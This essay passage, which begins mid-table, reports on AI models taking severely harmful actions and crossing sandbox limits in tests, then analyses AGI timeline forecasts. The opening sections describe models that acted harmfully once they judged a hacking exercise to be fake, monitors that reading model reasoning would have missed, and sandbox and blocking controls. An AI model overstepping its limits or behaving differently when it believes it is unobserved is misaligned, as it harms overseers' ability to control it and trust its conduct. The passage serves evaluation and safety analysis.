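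|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the coding tasks, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Good conduct in one unfamiliar situation is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in another. Greater capability does not always make conduct worse, since Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models and did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests.

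The rates probably overstate the danger, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models that took harmful actions in the hacking exercise also believed, correctly, that something about it was fake. The real incidents were rare, and the first three involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But as with rare diseases, a model can have an excellent average and still fail often in unusual situations.

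### Four combinations and their consequences

Competence and conduct can each extend to new situations or fail to, which gives four possibilities:

| | Conduct extends | Conduct does not extend |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence extends** | The system copes and does what people intended | The system copes, but pursues the wrong thing or uses unacceptable means |
| **Competence does not extend** | The system makes honest mistakes and may ask for help | The system fails at the task and ignores limits, but can do little that takes skill |

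If both capability and safe behaviour extend to unfamiliar situations, developers can deploy a system in them and monitor a sample of its work. Human approval would matter mainly for irreversible actions. It is hard to know whether a system meets this condition, because a clean record on familiar tests, which Sonnet 4.5 had on blackmail, does not establish it.

When a well-behaved system reaches the limits of its competence, the problem is one for experts more than for security staff. Such a system suits familiar work, with a person checking its answers on unusual cases. Monitoring should measure its accuracy on collections of rare cases. Good conduct helps because the system would report its uncertainty, but it must first detect that a case is beyond its competence, and the language models that diagnosed rare diseases were badly overconfident.

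When neither competence nor safe conduct extends to unprecedented circumstances, the failures are mostly clumsy and easy to see, so simple monitoring catches many of them. People should still approve actions wherever a clumsy mistake could do serious damage, for example in a power plant. This outcome is reassuring to someone who thinks that training frequency limits everything, but it is not stable. A developer who adds practice tasks to improve the system's competence but not its conduct creates the most dangerous combination, in which competence extends to new circumstances and safe conduct does not.

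A system that is competent but does not behave well needs restrictions on what it can reach, because good work is no sign that its aims are right. After the incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to seal and check each sandbox, confirm that every task is solvable, and write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. A model that comes to doubt a claim about its environment then still has an instruction to follow.

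Monitoring has to stop an action before it takes effect, and it cannot rely on the model's own explanations. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incident records, the new ones that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Others, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

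The same system can combine competence and safe behaviour differently in different subjects. Language models still lack competence on many rare diseases, but agents in the July attack found previously unknown software flaws. An attempt at hacking, like a proof, is quick to check. Systems are therefore most likely to be competent without behaving safely in subjects where results can be checked quickly and easily, and persistent frequency effects offer little protection there.

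Human approval has its own weakness, because the people who approve may never have seen such a situation either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

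## What each outcome would mean for forecasts of general capability

Forecasters usually predict general capability by extending trends in what language models can already do. If the models do much worse on unusual work, and the trends mostly measure ordinary work, the forecast dates will be too early. The size of the error depends on how the forecaster chose the date and what the date refers to.

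### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and explains its method in unusual detail, forecasts two milestones. An *Automated Coder* is an AI that is so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard than general capability.

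The group first used time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR measures this on software tasks. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one.

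Suppose, for illustration, that today's best model has a horizon of four hours at 80% success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about nine times. That would take 36 months at the new rate and 49 months at the old one. Reaching a horizon of three working years instead of one would take another six months at the new rate.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In August 2026 they therefore added two methods. The one they prefer extends *coding uplift*, the number of times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

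months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. With these values, the formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which would end in spring 2028.

That date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because engineers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which is probably an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 4 gives 13 months and an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months.

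The remaining method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks and is rising by about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow.

All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their views. They also compared events with their 2025 scenario and found progress running at about 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

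### Current forecasts and their definitions

Other forecasts come from panels. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has questions about two kinds of AI system. Its "weakly general AI" must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game from less than 100 hours of play. Its "first general AI system" must also pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners and assemble a model car from instructions when given a robot body.

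| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
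| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

In August the AI Futures Project said its forecast timelines had shortened slightly since April. The forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government limits or voluntary pauses.

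The median estimate from the institute's panel was an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Together with the conditional median, that implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The 22-year gap between Kokotajlo's date and the experts' date comes partly from their different definitions. Suppose AI outperforms professionals in 95 of 100 occupations by 2030 and in the last five by 2045. Under the institute's definition, AGI would arrive in 2045, 15 years after AI surpassed professionals in the first 95. A frequency effect that persisted in only a few fields would delay a milestone that covers "every" occupation but barely affect when an Automated Coder arrives.

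### Where a frequency limit would enter

Time horizons might not show a limit in models' abilities because of how researchers choose the tasks. Benchmark tasks have to be ones a program can score, and checking and retrying help most on those tasks. In *Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant complains that language models soon beat benchmarks that are easy to verify, while nobody uses the ones that are hard to verify. Another, who was working on a METR paper, agrees that this is a big limitation of the paper. Horizons could keep doubling every four months even if models are weak on rare work that is slow to check.

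Lifland points out that the AI Futures model implicitly assumes data improves as fast as algorithms do. He guesses that modelling data separately would push the forecast a bit later, at least where synthetic data is a poor substitute. Persistent frequency effects would make that delay longer, because each unusual kind of work would need its own data.

A limit would also affect *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running. The AI Futures model has AI automate coding before research taste, and how fast taste improves largely determines how quickly AI research then speeds itself up. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans in research taste, which led him to expect an Automated Coder sooner. But that evaluation used only verifiable tasks, so, like the horizons, it doesn't measure performance on tasks that are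 hard to verify.

In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, says that many people lengthened their forecasts during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI is. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at that point, but within about three months he moved it earlier, to mid-2028, because of faster progress on coding tasks. Progress on coding is good evidence about an Automated Coder but much weaker evidence about work that has no tests.

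### Three outcomes

The earlier measurements don't show whether the frequency effect will fade, turn into extra cost, or keep limiting what models can do. The table compares each outcome with a forecast that gives some weight to all three.

| Outcome | Input that changes | Automated coding | Automated AI research | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect fades | Less data needed for each new skill | Slightly earlier | Earlier | Much earlier |
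| Computing power pays for it | More computing needed for each unusual task | Little change | Somewhat later | Later, depending on prices |
| It binds where checking is slow | Trends cover a smaller share of all work | Little change | Later, by an uncertain amount | Much later |

If the effect fades, the three milestones move closer together, because the improvement that helps with unusual code also helps with unusual legal cases and unusual patients. This would barely change Kokotajlo's forecast, which already extends the trend with little allowance for such a limit. It should change the forecasts of the institute's experts a great deal.

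The delay from extra computing depends on how quickly the cost of computing falls. An earlier example imagined that the rarest items needed either 64 times or a million times as many tokens as the most common. These are the delays before the rarest tasks become as cheap as common tasks are now, with invented rates of falling cost:

| Extra tokens for the rarest tasks | Cost falls tenfold each year | Cost falls threefold each year |
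|---|---|---|
| 64 times | 1.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 6 years | 12.6 years |

Companies would not wait that long for valuable results. OpenAI's search on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much a company will pay for one answer. The milestones would therefore arrive in order of each task's value, and AI research would probably come early because a better model is worth billions of dollars. But agents doing expensive research use chips that a company could otherwise use to train models or run experiments, so AI research would speed itself up more slowly.

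If the limit applies wherever checking is slow, the milestones would be far apart. An Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 and general capability in 2045, and a forecaster who treated the first as a sign of the second would be badly wrong. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) already puts the milestones slightly further apart than Lifland does, expecting the Automated Coder a little earlier and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI a little later.

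But the third outcome might not last. If AI research is easy to check, automated researchers could find a method without the limit. General capability would then follow soon after automated research, even though language models never reached it themselves.

### Whether AI research escapes the limit

Much of AI research looks easy to check, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a training run produces a score for how well the model predicts text. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said that, as rated by its own models, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

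OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

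Both companies measured their own systems, and both have commercial reasons to report progress. Even if the figures are accurate, they mostly describe work that someone else defined. Writing 80% of the code also doesn't mean doing 80% of the research, since people may spend most of their time on the other parts of the research.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested the less well-defined part directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

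Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge answers that differ from their own harshly. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the failures came where the argument that work is easy to check is weakest. An agent can use tests to check that its code runs, but not whether an experiment answers the question or whether the answer is interesting.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a broader conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. It finds that the real tasks AI can complete are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. The length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to benchmarks built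 from tasks that can be graded automatically.

His data are hard to dismiss because they come from the work that matters most for the claim about AI research. But staff may give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would bias the data by making the measured horizon grow more slowly than ability. The data also cannot show whether rarity makes these tasks hard, since a messy task may be hard because nobody wrote down what it required.

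Even a small share of slow work limits the overall speed. If AI does a fraction s of research k times faster and the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

With Kokotajlo's uplift of 20 for the part that AI does, research as a whole goes 1.9 times faster if that part is half of the work, 4.2 times faster if it is 80%, and about 10 times faster if it is 95%. These shares are invented, but they show why the remaining human judgement matters so much. Halstead raises a similar possibility for coding, where progress might slow once an AI's judgement and trustworthiness, which improve more slowly than its technical skill, become the bottleneck.

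Researchers can partly get around the bottleneck by running more experiments and relying less on judgement. That works for small experiments, but nobody can do thousands of training runs at frontier scale. When the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, it predicted somewhat slower AI self-improvement.

The limit therefore doesn't apply to the engineering in AI research, but it still partly applies to choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third outcome, automated AI research would arrive later than automated coding but probably well before general capability, because a training run produces results in weeks while a clinical trial takes years.

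### From "limited" to "late"

Many sceptics conclude from the limits of language models that general capability is a long way off. Thane Ruthenis makes one of the more detailed versions of this argument in *A Bear Case* (2025). He thinks that reinforcement learning will not generalise far beyond domains where solutions are easy to verify. In his picture, a model can solve only the problems whose solutions appear in its training data and problems very close to them. He thinks people overestimate how far models generalise because they have little idea which problems are in the data.

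He expects language models to become useful tools by the 2030s, but not to replace researchers or engineers. He thinks someone will then find a different approach, either a small change to current models or something completely new. In March 2025, his rough guess was that this would take five to fifteen years, or until 2030 to 2040.

Ruthenis's dates are surprisingly close to the forecasts he was arguing against. His range starts within a few months of Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, which is mid-2030. The two disagree about whether language models can do the job, but a forecaster who thinks language models are limited can still expect little delay if, like Ruthenis, he thinks only a few ideas are missing.

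Ruthenis did not expect mathematics to be "solved", and he said that if it were, the consequences might invalidate his other predictions. Models have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, among many other results. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that more proofs were appearing rapidly, including from Google. This does not quite meet Ruthenis's condition, since models still fail on most open problems, but it does contradict his prediction that reports of AI discoveries would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.

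But mathematics is also the easiest subject to check, so his claim about easy verification still stands. A reader who accepts that claim should now expect language models to go much further in checkable subjects than he predicted, and should be less sure about other subjects.

Some sceptics go much further than Ruthenis and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at less than one in a thousand. They list research problems that language models have not solved, such as learning continually and learning from a few examples, and argue that even a new method discovered tomorrow could not become a working system in seven years. In late 2025 it was still reasonable to say that no language model had produced a new theoretical insight or could cope with an unfamiliar game, but results since then in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 make both claims hard to defend. The list of unsolved problems holds up better, because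 models still do not learn from experience after training. But the list does not justify such an extreme probability, which requires near certainty about how long several discoveries will take.

### How soon a new method might arrive

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which Scott Alexander published in May 2026, attacks that step. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He then uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for some time will last about as long again. In one common version, if a years have passed since the last such event, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

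a / (a + t)

Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the median wait for the next advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. If AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. By the same formula, the chance within six years is 40% for an advance the size of the transformer and 27% for one the size of deep learning. Both are hundreds of times higher than the most confident sceptics allow.

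Alexander adds that a new method would spread faster than the transformer did. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into building larger models, and companies already have the computing power. He also expects them to try existing proposals as soon as current methods stop improving, so progress would resume after a few months of confusion.

Lindy's law is a weak basis for forecasting a date, because it derives a probability from a single interval and uses nothing else known about the problem. Also, an advance as important as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needed two separate advances, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving by a certain date, the chance of both by then would be about 6%. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objects that developers cannot turn a model that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning, because they would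 have to train a model to keep learning from the start. If so, a new method might not build directly on language models.

Alexander's argument still works against anyone who thinks AGI must be far off just because it needs a new method. To defend a late date, a sceptic has to say how many advances are missing and why researchers will take decades to find them.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees with the sceptics about language models but is more alarmed about AI than most of their critics. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never, for instance, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. This is an extreme case of slow checking, since the result takes years to appear. He thinks a different learning method, closer to the human brain's, will be able to build such a company.

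Byrnes expects this method to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card to train a system of human ability. He thinks it would look unimpressive until shortly before it worked. Once it was clearly relevant, reaching superintelligence would take zero to two years and up to about 30 person-years of research. He guesses that the method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050.

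On this view, benchmark trends are almost useless for predicting when general capability will arrive. Time horizons could level off for years, a frequency effect could persist in every language model, and the next system could still arrive with little warning. Evidence that language models are limited would support this account of how AGI arrives but would hardly change estimates of when it will arrive.

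One of the first replies to Byrnes disputes that the transition would be abrupt. The commenter argues that developers would have weak versions of the new method before strong ones and would combine them with language models, which would smooth the transition. Someone would also use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter estimates that the Go program AlphaZero would have needed roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play, so even a method that doesn't learn from human examples takes time to pass through the human range.

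The reply is persuasive about methods that improve with more computing, as nearly every successful method has. The only direct evidence for Byrnes's claim that one simple idea separates current AI from AGI is that brains exist. His other premise has weakened since he wrote, because new proofs of old conjectures go beyond the limit he described. He argued that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge.

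### How far evidence should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that frequency puts a binding limit on language models. She gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some date if the limit exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't. All the numbers here are invented. Her overall forecast is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

She then sees evidence that is three times likelier without a limit than with one. The odds of a limit fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 3, so her credence in it falls from 50% to 25%. The new forecast is

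0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%

Fairly strong evidence has moved the forecast by only ten points, which is the change in her credence (25 points) multiplied by the difference that the limit makes (40 points). A second, independent and equally strong piece of evidence would cut her credence to 10% and raise the forecast to 56%. No amount of such evidence could raise it above 60%, because the remaining doubt is not about frequency.

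If Alexander persuades her that a new method could arrive soon, she might raise the chance she gives if there is a limit from 20% to 45%. The same evidence would then move her forecast by about 4 points. The limit hardly affects an Automated Coder, so she might put the chances of one at 70% with a limit and 75% without, and the evidence would move that forecast by about 1 point. So a debate about frequency can be important for understanding language models but matter little for some forecasts.

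The example also treats "a limit" as one hypothesis, which makes successes in mathematics look more informative than they are. Suppose she splits her 50% equally between a limit that applies everywhere and one that applies only where checking is slow. A striking proof is three times as likely without a limit as with one that applies everywhere, but it is just as likely with a limit that doesn't apply to mathematics. After seeing the proof, she should give 60% to no limit, 10% to the limit everywhere and 30% to the limit where checking is slow. Using the original chances of 20% with a limit and 60% without one, her forecast rises from 40% to 44% instead of 50%. The probability of a limit only where checking is slow also rises, from 25% to 30%.
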